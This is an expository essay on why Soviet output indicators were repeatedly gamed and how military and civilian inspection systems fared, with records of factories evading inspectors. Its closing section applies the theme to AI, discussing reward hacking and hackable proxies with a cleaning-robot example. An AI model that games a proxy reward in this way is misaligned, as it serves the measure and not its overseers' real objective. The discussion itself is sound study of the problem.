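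Osadchenko considered the ministry's experience a success. In 1978 its labour productivity rose by 5.5 percent and its average wage by 2.5 percent, while material costs per rouble of output fell by 0.2 percent, as planners wanted. But these results could have come from better work or from a switch to products with higher norms. In the example above, a factory with idle workers could raise its net output per employee by 80 percent simply by making B.

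The Soviet press also became a poorer source of evidence about net output. Economists had argued about the indicator throughout the 1970s, but Kushnirsky says they stopped once the Central Committee approved it. Unwelcome observations like Osadchenko's could still appear in print, at least in an article that supported the reform.

The decree's failure is weak evidence about how net output would work if a factory's rewards depended on it, because planners did not rely on it fully. *Soviet Central Planning* (Hewett, 1984) calls the decree "virtually stillborn". Coal, oil and gas producers continued to use gross output to measure productivity. *The View of Foreign Analysts on the Reform of the Soviet Planning* (Nazarenko, 2021) recounts a case that the British economist Philip Hanson used to criticise the decree. A steelworks reported productivity growth under the new rules, but its ministry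 fined it for missing the plan in tonnes, so its manager had good reason to treat tonnes as the real target.

### The treadmill of reforms

Kushnirsky describes a regular cycle. Planners introduce an indicator as a remedy for the economy. After some time its faults become obvious, specialists write memos about them, and articles follow if the authorities permit a discussion. A few years later the authorities may change the indicator, and the cycle starts again. He says nobody examined the likely faults beforehand partly because planners had to appear to be improving something. Many also sincerely hoped that the next indicator would have fewer faults, and they could not propose changing the system's principles.

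Some hoped to escape the cycle with a single measure of how demanding a plan was. Kushnirsky's institute worked on this from the late 1960s. Researchers proposed ways to combine productivity with the use of capacity, including multiplying them, but could not agree on how much each should count. In 1980, Gosplan instructed supervisors to choose one or two indicators from a familiar list of capacity use, productivity, quality and cost.

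In 1979 the American economist Gertrude Schroeder called the successive changes a "treadmill of reforms". Hewett accepts the description but calls it incomplete, because Western specialists were on the treadmill too. Every year they wrote that the Soviet economy needed reform, and when a reform came it had no lasting importance. He notes that the complaints of the early 1980s closely resembled those of the early 1960s. Factories still ignored their customers, made poor goods and accepted high costs to fulfil the plan. In 1984 the government began new experiments in five ministries.

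Some of the repeated changes undid earlier reforms. Hewett says that ministries had reversed the 1965 cut in compulsory indicators by the early 1970s. Baydakov and Mau write in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy* that Kosygin himself blamed Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance for ruining his reform. Kushnirsky thinks planners would probably have decentralised further if the first steps had worked, and he rejects the idea that they spoiled a promising start. These accounts disagree about how much the indicators themselves caused the later failure.

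### Gains that lasted for a time

Some of the reforms may have helped at first. Baydakov and Mau credit the 1965 reform with faster growth, which they put at 3.5 to 5.5 percent a year in 1966–70. But Hewett gives an average of 5 percent for the first half of the 1960s, so most of that range would mean no acceleration. In the official figures Kushnirsky reports, national income grew by 41 percent in 1966–70, 28 percent in 1971–75 and 21 percent in 1976–80. This decline could reflect an early gain that faded or a long slowdown with other causes.

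The effects of the new indicators are hard to isolate because in 1965 the government also abolished the regional economic councils and returned industry to central ministries. Kushnirsky says that plan fulfilment, wages and bonuses rose considerably in the first years of the reform, with no real effect on output in physical units. If he is right, much of the reform's apparent success was only improvement on the indicators.

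Two narrower changes have clearer results. In 1971–75, power stations had a target for reducing the fuel they burned per kilowatt-hour. Osadchenko reports that fuel use fell by 26 grams per kilowatt-hour, which saved 21 million tonnes of standard fuel, worth about 350 million roubles. Workers received 57.1 million roubles in extra bonuses. He attributes the whole saving to the target, although newer power stations would probably have burned less fuel anyway. In the same years, a sales target encouraged power suppliers to push unnecessary electricity on their customers, so some of the power that stations produced more efficiently may not have been needed.

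The other change began in 1967 at a chemical plant in Shchekino. The plant received a fixed wage fund and could use the savings from a smaller workforce to raise the pay of those who stayed. It shed 853 workers in less than two years, about a tenth of its staff by Kushnirsky's estimate, and the ministry helped find them other jobs. The Central Committee allowed several more enterprises to try the scheme, but the experiments ended in the 1970s. The authorities feared large-scale layoffs. Factories also became reluctant to cut staff as control over wages tightened, because cuts would only have brought them higher targets.

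## Why did each new Soviet indicator fail in a new place?

Sales targets led Soviet managers to favour goods with expensive inputs, and net output targets gave them a reason to favour goods that took a lot of labour. Kushnirsky says that factories judged by profit also tended to make expensive goods. Economists explain this pattern in several ways and disagree about whether a better indicator could have ended it.

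### Effort moves to what is paid

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides limited attention among several tasks for an employer. The more attention the agent gives to one task, the harder it becomes to attend to the others. A bonus for one task therefore increases the agent's effort on that task but also draws attention away from the rest.

In one of their examples, a builder renovates a house. The customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is, and careless work is worthless. For a fixed wage, the builder will do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided between care and punctuality, so the customer can ask for both. If the customer adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder focuses only on finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no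 bonus.

In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile. If the agent does some of each task and measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus rate on the measured task reduces to:

bonus rate = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 16. If d is 0.5, the best rate is 2, far below the measured work's value of 10. If d is 1, the best rate is −6, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the rate should be higher than 10.

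A patch often adds a neglected attribute to the measure. Suppose a manager has 12 units of effort to spread over three attributes of a product, and pay depends on the weakest attribute that planners measure. The manager divides the effort equally among the measured attributes and gives none to the rest.

| Attributes measured | Effort on each attribute | Value if it is the product of the three | Value if it is the sum of their square roots |
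|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Two | 6, 6, 0 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Three | 4, 4, 4 | 64 | 6.00 |

When value is the product of several attributes, each one is essential. Boots that fall apart are useless, however many the factory makes. With three such attributes, adding a measure of the second gains nothing, and the whole gain comes from measuring the third. Patching brings gradual gains only when more of one attribute can partly make up for less of another, as when value is a sum of their square roots.

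The same example shows when a fixed wage is better. Suppose that without a bonus the manager puts in only 9 units of effort but spreads them equally, as planners ask. The value is 27 in the first case and 5.20 in the second. Both are higher than the values from measuring one or two attributes, and only measuring all the attributes gives a higher value.

Full measurement works here because pay depends on the weakest attribute. Most Soviet bonus formulas lacked this safeguard, because they added their terms together.

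If this explanation is right, gaming should have been worst where planners found output hardest to measure. Figures in Harrison and Kim's *Plans, Prices, and Corruption* (2006) allow a rough test. Planners valued output at fixed plan prices so that factories could not meet their targets by raising prices. But when a factory introduced or modified a product, planners based its price on the factory's reported costs. Factories therefore kept changing their products, sometimes only superficially, and shifted production towards the newer, better-priced ones. Official statistics recorded the resulting inflation as growth.

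Harrison and Kim estimate this hidden inflation by subtracting the CIA's growth rates from the official ones for 1951 to 1987. They put it at 5.6 percent a year in machinery, 2.8 in chemicals, 1.1 in ferrous metals and 0.1 in fuels. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, because it is much easier to count tonnes of coal than to judge whether a new machine is better than the old one. Light industry fits less well, because clothes and shoes also vary a lot but hidden inflation there was only 1.1 percent. The test also misses gaming that does not affect prices, such as shipping more stone with the coal.

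The model implies that bonuses should be weaker, but Granick's account of the Soviet Union in the 1930s shows that a small bonus does little good if promotion depends on the same figure.

### The ratchet effect

Managers also hid capacity, whichever indicator planners used. The usual explanation is the ratchet effect, in which good results raise later targets. In an example from Cliff, if a factory proposed a technical improvement, planners added the expected savings to its target, and the manager paid a penalty if the savings did not appear. Cliff quotes a Soviet critic who said the bonus system often rewarded "technical stagnation".

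Suppose a factory earns 10 roubles for each unit above its target, and each year planners move the target halfway towards actual output. If the factory makes one extra unit this year and then returns to normal output, it earns 10 roubles now, but the higher targets cost it 5 roubles next year, 2.50 the year after, then 1.25, and so on. These losses add up to 10 roubles, so a director who stays for decades gains only by getting the money sooner, while one who leaves after next year keeps 5 roubles. The frequent job changes of the 1930s should therefore have weakened the ratchet effect. Weitzman analysed this trade-off over many periods, with uncertain output, in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

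Economists have disputed whether Soviet planners set targets this way. Granick argued in 1980 that the statistics showed they did not. *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* (1982) replies that Granick's own Soviet sources show a ratchet, and that East German planners adjusted targets afterwards, partly in response to performance.

Even when planners raise targets after good results, managers do not always hold back output. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues, 1987) models a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. This manager produces less than the maximum only under certain conditions. Planners can even use this ratchet to learn how fast average capacity is growing.

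Competition between employers may also matter. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a substantial ratchet effect in experiments without labour market competition, and almost none in those with it. Soviet directors could change jobs, but nearly all the jobs were with the same state, so their position was closer to the experiments without competition.

The ratchet effect gives managers the same reason to hold back on any indicator. This can explain why they kept hiding capacity under a new indicator, but not why they would switch from expensive materials to labour-heavy products.

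### A bonus for honest forecasts

In 1971 planners began to introduce a bonus scheme to make factories reveal what they could produce. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analyses a simplified version with one indicator, such as output. Planners first give the factory a tentative target T₀ and a tentative bonus B₀. The factory then chooses its own target T, which changes the planned bonus:

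planned bonus = B₀ + β(T − T₀)

At the end of the year the factory has produced y, and planners adjust the bonus again:

- If y is at least T, the factory receives the planned bonus plus α(y − T).
- If y is less than T, it receives the planned bonus minus γ(T − y).

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. A promised unit then earns more than a unit produced beyond the promise, and each unit of shortfall costs more than promising it earned. Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 percent below β, and γ at least 30 percent above it.

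Take a tentative target of 100 units, a tentative bonus of 1,000 roubles, and coefficients of 7, 10 and 13. A factory that knows it can make 110 units has these choices:

| Target the factory chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 110 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +70 | 1,070 |
| 110 | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 120 | 1,200 | −130 | 1,070 |

The honest forecast pays best. If the factory is unsure of its output, raising the target by one unit gains β − α if output reaches the new target and loses γ − β if it does not. The factory gets the highest expected bonus by choosing a target that it has the following chance of meeting:

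probability of meeting the target = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the coefficients above, the probability of meeting the target is one half, so the factory announces its median forecast. A manager who dislikes risk, or who expects a failed plan to damage their career, will choose a lower target. If the career damage makes each missing unit as bad as losing 50 roubles, the probability rises to 40/43, so the manager picks a target that the factory will meet 93 percent of the time. This may help explain the caution that Kushnirsky observed after 1965, when bonus rates also favoured planned output.

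Weitzman explains that planners kept targets instead of just paying for output because factories depended on one another's products, so planners needed to know in advance roughly what each would make. An unexpected surplus of an intermediate good is almost worthless, while a shortage can stop production elsewhere.

But the result holds only within one planning period. Planners intended to fix T₀, B₀ and the coefficients for five years, which made the ratchet less severe but did not remove it. Suppose they base the next five-year plan on output in the last year of the current one and keep the tentative bonus at 1,000 roubles. A factory that makes 110 units that year earns 1,100 roubles, but its next tentative target is 110, so the same output will then earn only 1,000. If it announces and makes 100 units instead, it loses 100 roubles once and can then earn an extra 100 roubles a year by working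 at full capacity.

Planners could prevent this by promising to ignore past performance, but they would lose useful information. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole note in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that planners typically revise incentive schemes over time to reflect what performance reveals. Weitzman didn't know whether Soviet planners would keep the coefficients fixed, and pointed out that the authorities had adjusted earlier schemes to reduce differences between factories' bonuses. According to Kushnirsky, the rates at which factories earned bonuses for meeting the same target did later vary substantially over time.

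The model also takes the mix of products and inputs as given. It can lead a factory to forecast its sales or net output honestly, but the factory may still plan to reach that figure with the wrong goods.

### Buyers, prices and losses

Customers who can refuse bad goods discourage suppliers from neglecting attributes that planners do not measure, but Soviet customers rarely had that option. Each year the State Arbitration Committee examined thousands of complaints about broken contracts, and Kushnirsky says the buyer was always the injured party. As long as suppliers could sell almost anything, they could shift their gaming to any attribute that the current indicator left out.

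Prices did not help, because planners based them on reported costs, not on how scarce or useful a product was. Profits therefore depended heavily on which goods a factory made. In the clothing industry, the best factories were about four times as profitable as the worst, and sales growth depended more on the price and quality of fabrics than on how well a factory worked. In 1967 planners raised average prices by 80 percent for coal and 25 percent for electricity, but profitability still differed too much between industries for one set of bonus rules to suit them all.

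Planners responded by adapting the bonus rules to different factories. Some factories earned bonuses for total sales, others for sales growth or profit. For coal, planners calculated special prices solely to guarantee each bonus fund a minimum size. These adjustments protected factories from differences they could not control, but weakened the link between performance and reward.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem, which he called the "soft budget constraint". A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to avoid waste, even if its main indicator is profit. Harrison and Kim object that if the state always supplied money, it is hard to see why managers worked so hard to get more of it from their customers. They argue that the extra money had no planned use, so managers could spend it as they chose. Managers often broke the rules to get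 it and then spent it on fulfilling the plan. A state bailout could cover losses without giving managers this freedom, so the objection limits Kornai's explanation without refuting it.

Kushnirsky thinks the underlying problem was a lack of what he calls economic responsibility. Managers could earn bonuses for success, but nobody paid out of their own pocket for wasting resources. His best evidence comes from construction, because the 1965 reform did not change the main investment targets. Official norms allowed four to five years to build a factory, so annual spending should have been 20 to 25 percent of the total cost of the projects under way. In 1970 it was only about a third of that, because ministries had started far too many projects. The problem then grew worse between 1975 and 1979, when the value of unfinished projects rose by 29.9 billion roubles while the fund that paid for investment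 rose by only 12.5 billion.

Waste on this scale occurred in construction without a new indicator, so the frequent indicator changes elsewhere cannot be the whole explanation. But the construction case does not prove that a lack of responsibility was the cause, because the old investment targets may also have been bad.

Superiors had their own reasons to leave room for gaming, because they benefited both from vague plans and from the success that the factories below them reported. Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, found in files from the 1930s that ministries fought to keep their plans as general as possible, for example by leaving out details about individual enterprises. Harrison and Kim add that general plans spared planners the responsibility for specific assignments. In 1967 ministries gained the right to change factories' physical output targets during the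 year, after consulting Gosplan. Officials who preferred some vagueness would have had to apply any more exact indicator.

The files also give reason to doubt that anyone had clearly defined the true objective. The Politburo set the investment budget and broad figures such as the output of heavy industry, but it rarely set targets for particular products other than grain. Technical specialists and ministries settled the rest by bargaining. Planners therefore had no detailed statement of what the leadership wanted to check an indicator against.

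### The dispute over a universal indicator

These explanations differ on what a perfect indicator could have achieved. In the multitask model, gaming ends once the indicator measures every attribute that matters, although product changes can keep adding new attributes. The ratchet effect would persist even with a perfect indicator, unless planners could commit to leaving targets alone or managers could move to other employers. Under the institutional explanations, gaming will keep moving until buyers can refuse goods and somebody bears the cost of waste.

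Soviet mathematical economists were more hopeful, and believed that better prices and calculations could produce a sound indicator. Their method, mathematical programming, finds the best plan that limited resources allow. It also values each scarce resource by how much one more unit would improve the plan. Leonid Kantorovich, who pioneered the method, wanted planners to base prices on these values.

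The earlier coat example shows the appeal of this idea. A factory replaced cloth worth 60 roubles with cloth worth 110, and its gross output rose from 100 to 150. Suppose these are the cloths' true scarcity values, and the better cloth raises the coat's value to buyers only from 100 to 120. An indicator that subtracts the value of the cloth from the value of the coat falls from 40 to 10, so the factory has no reason to switch. If labour also had a scarcity value, this indicator, unlike net output, would give no credit for unnecessary labour.

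Liberman's plan for using profit was less ambitious. The *Liberman Proposal* kept central price-setting but called for more flexible price adjustments. Learning to make new products temporarily reduced profits, so factories would earn larger bonuses when their plans contained more new products and smaller ones for long-established goods. These bonuses were meant to correct that fault in the profit indicator, but they could also have rewarded the superficial product changes that caused hidden inflation.

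Kushnirsky rejected the mathematical economists' conclusion, arguing that it depended on hidden assumptions: that the people who use resources bear risks in proportion to the profits they seek, that buyers show what they want through a market, and that prices reflect buyers' preferences. None of these assumptions held in the Soviet economy. He thought the search for the right criterion gave people the false impression that the economy would run well once they found it.

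The data were also unreliable, because factories padded their reports of how much material each product needed. Scarcity values calculated from these reports would have been wrong, and faster computers could not have corrected them. Factories would also have had more reason to distort the figures if the calculation had more influence.

Some researchers at Kushnirsky's institute searched for a universal formula without finding one. Others sent teams to inspect production capacity at representative factories, which planners had almost stopped doing after 1965. Kushnirsky says the inspections were more successful, but he gives no figures.

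## Under what conditions have targets stayed reliable?

Soviet weapons factories had output targets and state-covered losses, just as boot and chandelier factories did. Yet Western specialists respected Soviet tanks, aircraft and small arms, while few people respected Soviet consumer goods. One difference was that the army kept its own inspectors in the factories that supplied it. In 1987 the government copied this arrangement for civilian industry, with much poorer results.

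### Inspectors who answered to the army

The military system was called *voenpriemka*, or military acceptance. *Voenpriemka* (Harrison and Simonov, 2000) describes it using Soviet archives, mostly from the 1930s. A statute of February 1930 allowed the defence ministry to place military representatives in factories. They worked there every day but answered only to the ministry. They could watch production, read factory records, test finished goods and reject them. The ministry and the industry agreed on each specification, and neither could change it alone.

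By 1940 more than 20,000 people did this work. The country had 218 specialised defence factories in 1939, and many civilian factories also took military orders. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical team had 30 to 50 members.

Every factory, military or civilian, also had its own quality department. Its inspectors reported to the industrial ministry, but the factory paid their wages and bonuses, and the ministry had an output plan to fulfil. In civilian industry, inspectors often relaxed standards towards the end of the month or passed defective goods on a promise of later repairs.

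In 1938 Mikhail Kaganovich, who ran the defence industry, proposed that quality control departments should answer to the factory director, who could then no longer share the blame for bad goods with the ministry. The head of the army's engineering administration objected that engineering factories already worked this way and their quality control was just as poor. Harrison and Simonov conclude that the inspectors' level within the industry hardly mattered compared with whether they worked for the supplier or the customer.

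The army had good reason to want strict inspectors, because soldiers would suffer first if weapons failed. Most ministries could report success in tonnes, metres or numbers of operations, but nobody measured national security that way, so the army also had less reason than other organisations to accept bad goods to meet a plan figure.

Customers without such an interest made poor inspectors. From 1936 specialised agencies did most industrial building, and the customer had to sign for the work before the bank paid. But customers tended to help builders conceal breaches of contract and inflate costs. The bank's officials had to confirm the documents, but they had too few staff to visit the sites and could check only the paperwork.

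### Quality through rejection

Military representatives rejected much of what they inspected. In 1931, more than half of all shells and rifle cartridges failed inspection. In anecdotes from the 1950s and 1960s, the representatives rejected between 50 and 100 percent of a year's output at individual defence factories. Stansfield Turner, the head of the CIA, called this way of getting good weapons "brute force".

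Inspection can give the user good products even if it never teaches the factory to make them. Suppose inspectors catch nine out of ten defective shells and never reject a good one:

| Defective shells per 100 made | Shells accepted | Defective share of accepted shells | Shells made for every 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82 | 2.4% | 122 |
| 50 | 55 | 9.1% | 182 |

In both cases the army receives far better shells than the factory makes. But with the worse factory, the state has to pay for almost twice as many shells as the army can use, and nearly one accepted shell in eleven is still defective.

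Defence factories had little financial reason to reduce this waste. The finance minister, Grigorii Grinko, reported in 1937 that the army often paid a final price based on actual costs, which included the cost of defective goods. Factories also sold their rejects to other buyers, or to the army for training. Because goods were scarce, a reject could sell for more than the official price of a sound product. In September 1937 the government ordered factories to price rejects below sound products, and to charge the army at most 75 percent of the normal price for rejects used in training.

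The evidence that accepted weapons were good is mostly indirect. It comes from the weapons' reputation and from emigrants, who generally described the representatives as competent engineers. According to one emigrant account, some plants made three grades of nearly the same product: the best for the army, the next for export and the worst for ordinary domestic use. This is close to a controlled comparison because the grades shared the same management, but they had separate assembly lines and work teams with different pay, so the representatives' inspections can't explain all of the difference in quality.

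### How factories won over the inspectors

A factory could meet a high quality standard by making better products or by persuading the inspector to accept worse ones, which was sometimes cheaper. In the early 1930s many factories paid bonuses to military representatives, usually based on how much output the representatives accepted. Genrikh Iagoda, deputy head of the secret police, reported in 1933 that the bonuses made the representatives less attentive to quality.

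A new statute in 1934 banned industry from rewarding the defence ministry's representatives. Managers then offered them flats, furniture and cars, and sent the ministry glowing testimonials about them. In April 1938 the defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, banned all such services and told factory managers to stop asking him to reward his staff. Another statute in 1939 banned payments and favours of any kind. Each patch up to 1938 had left open another way to influence the representatives, who served as graders.

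In post-war interviews, emigrants described representatives who had covered up defective tank turrets and badly welded submarine structures. In their accounts, all of these representatives went to prison, but the emigrants would rarely have heard about cases that went undetected.

### Costs, which inspectors could not see

Military representatives were also supposed to check costs, but they largely failed at this. An inspector can fire a gun to see whether it works, but can only find out what it cost to make from the books, which the factory controlled.

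Factories often delayed their cost estimates until work had begun. The defence ministry then had to accept a provisional price and later cover whatever the factory had spent, plus a margin that was officially 3 percent. Some factories also kept representatives out of price discussions, citing secrecy. In one example from a 1935 party report, a chemical called V-10 cost at most 70,000 roubles a tonne to make but sold to the ministry for 123,900.

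Officials repeatedly tried to replace these arrangements with prices fixed in advance. They ordered the change in 1924, restricted provisional prices in 1937 and supposedly abolished cost-based pricing for aircraft in 1949. A review of aircraft prices for 1958 found that the practice was still common. In 1961 a senior official complained of margins of 30 to 40 percent in the defence industry.

The ratchet effect may help explain this difference between quality and costs. A factory that revealed low costs could expect planners to set a lower price next time. But if its guns passed inspection easily, the army could not tighten the specification without the industry's consent.

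### The civilian copy

The civilian system, *gospriemka* (state acceptance), began in January 1987 under the party leader Mikhail Gorbachev. It started at about 1,500 enterprises and concentrated on machinery. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), which relies mainly on the Soviet press, reports that these enterprises were only 3 percent of industrial facilities but made a fifth of industrial output. The inspectors were independent of the factories, but they worked for the state standards committee rather than the buyers.

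The inspectors were strict in the first months, when they rejected an average of 20 percent of the products they checked, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* (1988). *Economic Policy in the Soviet Union during the Years of Perestroika* (Polynov, 2024) uses trade union records to report higher rejection rates at two Leningrad plants. In one workshop of the Elektrosila works, just over 7 percent of output passed at the first attempt in January 1987. At a precision machine tool factory, inspectors sent back 30 to 50 percent.

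Workers lost bonuses when their products failed. One team leader wrote to a minister that average earnings had fallen 30 percent and that twenty people had retired in two months. The CIA counted at least five work stoppages. Industrial output in the first quarter was only 0.6 percent higher than a year earlier, though severe weather and transport problems in January also slowed growth.

Some factories responded to the inspectors by improving their work. A tractor plant in Ukraine had its engineers make measuring equipment, and a Moscow factory added a finishing process for its drills. A machine-tool plant near Moscow tied bonuses to whether a product passed on the first, second or third try. An observer said some technical standards had been "buried in dust" for ten years before the inspectors came.

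Other factories found ways around the inspectors:

- At least four called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, and delivered what they made before anyone could check it.
- One delayed inspections until dark, when defects were harder to see.
- In Latvia, staff sent rejected bicycles and mopeds back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, and then shipped them straight to shops.
- A director took acceptance stamps from earlier consignments and attached them to rejected ones.
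- One plant presented the same faulty scales to an inspector four times in a day, until the inspector gave in.

Managers and local officials also worked to weaken the official standard itself. A television factory in Vitebsk persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they recorded. Senior officials in Lithuania agreed with the standards committee that bicycles and motorcycles could deviate from the rules. One instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than forty "temporary" changes to its technical documents in about five months, which allowed it to keep making substandard goods with official approval.

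In the second quarter, rejections fell by 20 percent and industrial growth recovered to 2.4 percent. Better equipment and experience explain some of this, but so do exemptions, relaxed standards, bribes and threats. The CIA thought that the recovery in machine building by the middle of the year owed more to easier inspection than to better products. Rejections would fall whether products improved or inspection eased, so the rejection figures cannot show which mattered more.

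The inspectors probably remained in place into 1988, but with less power to reject output. The government had planned to add 727 enterprises to the scheme that January, and in April the CIA described it as still in effect at more than 1,200 machine-building enterprises. The CIA also reported that Moscow had relaxed some of the standards. Polynov's claim that the government had in practice dropped the scheme by the end of 1987, without any formal decision, therefore seems too strong. Harrison and Simonov call the scheme ineffective.

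### Why the copy did worse

Defence factories had first claim on good materials and skilled staff, and civilian machine builders recruited the people the defence industry had not hired. Harrison and Simonov consider this priority a necessary condition of the military system's limited success. Planners could not extend it to the whole economy, because some factories can have first claim only if others come after them.

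Many factories in the civilian scheme bought parts from suppliers outside it, so they were answerable for defects that arose elsewhere. Some inspectors began to reject incoming parts too, as military representatives did. The CIA thought this could create "pockets of quality", but warned that suppliers might send their bad parts to factories without inspectors, which would have moved the gaming to other customers.

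Rejections also reduce output more when many factories depend on one another. If three factories in a chain each lose 20 percent of their output to inspection, and nobody can repair the rejects, the last one delivers only 51 percent of what it would have without inspection. Factories did repair many of their rejects, but this took time and labour. The army could get its weapons by taking resources from civilian industry, but civilian industry had no comparable reserve to draw on.

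The government would not accept lower output in exchange for better quality. It wanted civilian machine builders to raise production by 43 percent between 1986 and 1990 while also improving quality and replacing much of their equipment. A Soviet economic journalist had explained that, under the older incentives, a manager could lose the job for missing the plan but would at worst be reprimanded for poor quality. The new inspectors made poor quality riskier for managers, but missing the plan remained nearly as risky as before.

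The civilian scheme also had little time to develop. Enterprises that tried it in 1986 needed four to seven months to recover, while the leadership had expected two or three. Many factories and inspectors started without simple measuring instruments. Military acceptance had also begun with enormous rejection rates, and it had needed several new statutes in its first decade. The civilian version might have done better with more years and lower output targets, but more time alone would probably not have been enough, because concessions had weakened the standards within months.

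### Uniform products

A target in physical units should work better for a uniform product, because there are fewer ways to make a tonne or a litre of it worse. Planners kept such targets for fuels, metals and basic chemicals throughout the Soviet period. Harrison and Kim estimated that hidden inflation was close to zero for fuels and high for machinery, which supports this expectation.

The production figures for the first half of 1987 show a similar contrast:

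| Product | Planned growth for 1987 (%) | Actual growth, January to June (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crude steel | 0 | 0.3 |
| Sulphuric acid | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Cement | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Tractors (total horsepower) | 2.0 | −5.5 |
| Excavators | 1.2 | −6.9 |
| Television sets | 4.1 | −10.0 |

Output of the uniform goods stayed close to plan or slightly above it, while output of the complex goods fell far short. But the new inspectors concentrated on machinery, so the difference may reflect where they worked rather than how reliable each target was.

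Uniform goods are easier to test, but someone still has to test them, because they too can be substandard. Between January and May 1987, three Ukrainian metal producers shipped tens of thousands of tonnes of substandard products without showing them to the inspectors. Anyone who looked only at tonnage would have counted this metal as good. In 1931, inspectors rejected most rifle cartridges, which are about as uniform as a manufactured product can be.

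Even a perfectly measured quantity can be the wrong thing to reward, as electricity sales were. The fuel-saving target for power stations had a better record because the planners' actual goal was to burn less fuel for the same electricity.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

The Soviet inspection systems differed in whom the checker served and in what the checker could examine:

| System | Whom the checker answered to | What the checker could examine | Result |
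|---|---|---|---|
| Military checks on quality | The army | Production and finished goods | Mostly good weapons, with much waste and some collusion |
| Military checks on cost | The army | Factory records, often withheld | Excessive prices for decades |
| Factory quality departments | The industrial ministry, though the factory paid them | Production and finished goods | Lax, especially near deadlines |
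| Acceptance of new buildings | The customer, with the bank confirming payment | The site for the customer, only documents for the bank | Widespread collusion |
| State acceptance from 1987 | The state standards committee | Finished goods, if the factory presented them | Strict for some months, then relaxed |

Comparing the military representatives with the factories' own departments suggests that it helps when the checker answers to the user. But the same representatives also checked costs, and those checks failed, so a loyal checker also needs direct access to what the target is meant to measure. Access was not enough for the building customers, who could easily inspect the site but gained too little from complaining.

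The user's power to refuse is harder to judge, because even the army had it only in part. It could reject a batch of shells but usually could not buy from a competitor. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, explain that the defence ministry compensated by testing quality before buying and by showing reluctance to buy, but still had to compromise with the supplier. Factories could refuse too. Every winter, disputes over prices and unpopular products delayed military contracts, and some orders had no producer. *Quantity versus quality in the Soviet market for weapons* describes this as a hold-up problem, in which the contractor used its power over a dependent buyer mainly to deliver poor quality.

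A buyer's ability to cope with the consequences of rejecting goods matters as much as its formal right to reject them. The army could wait for better shells in peacetime and had first claim on replacements. A civilian factory that refused a faulty machine might have had to go without one. The standards committee could reject goods on the factory's behalf but could not supply replacements.

The defence ministry also tried to reduce the ways a weapon could depart from its design. From 1933 it pressed factories to use standard drawings, measures and interchangeable parts. Until then, craftsmen had varied their methods and even the products, which made quality hard to judge. With interchangeable parts, an inspector can reject anything that does not fit. The change was due to finish in 1935, but skilled workers and engineers resisted it and stopped only during the war. Harrison and Simonov leave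 open how much of the expected benefit followed, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between inspectors.

Predictable checks made it easy for factories to cheat. The factories that produced goods at night in 1987 knew when the inspectors went home. Surprise visits or automatic recording would have made cheating harder, but these systems didn't regularly use either, so their history cannot show how much difference such methods make.

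The case for moderate stakes is mixed. Workers and managers evaded state acceptance because they could lose up to 30 percent of their earnings. But quality targets held up better in the defence industry, where the stakes were at least as high and some representatives who colluded went to prison. High stakes increase the reward for both gaming and honest work, so they are most dangerous where gaming is the easier of the two, as it was when a factory only had to wait for the inspector to leave.

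Stable targets may also have helped the army, since the specification for a gun did not tighten just because a factory met it. But military and civilian inspection also differed in supplies, staff, customers and time, and one pair of cases is not enough to determine how much each difference contributed.

### Targets that nobody rechecks

An indicator can look reliable for years because nobody tests it against anything else. Soviet planners wanted machine builders to introduce new products, and the reported share of new products in output exceeded the plan in both 1987 (9 percent against 7.6) and 1988 (11.4 percent against 9.2, according to the CIA and DIA's *The Soviet Economy in 1988*, published in 1989). But the CIA had reported that many enterprises made small adjustments to old machines and classified them as new. The Soviet press also found that almost a quarter of newly produced machines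 that supposedly met world technological standards did not.

The most informative check on a falling rejection rate is to re-examine goods that have passed inspection, because this can reveal mistakes and collusion that the inspector's figures leave out. A 1987 re-examination of the March output of textile machinery factories in Tashkent showed that state inspectors had accepted obviously substandard equipment.

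## When can repeated correction be proved to converge?

In a mathematical model, researchers can vary one condition at a time and prove whether correction converges, which they cannot do with Soviet history. These proofs rely on strong assumptions and apply only where those assumptions hold.

### Proxies that nobody can game

Patching might converge on a proxy that cannot be gamed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never reduce the expected value of the true objective. A proxy is therefore hackable if some policy scores higher on it than another policy but serves the true objective less well.

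The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If a patch adds the bedroom, the proxy becomes unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen. It scores some plans equally that the owner would rank differently, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one.

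This works only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also act at random, the patched proxy is hackable, because it ranks the following two policies in the wrong order. One cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, so its expected proxy score and its true value are both 0.5. The other cleans the kitchen every day, which scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1.

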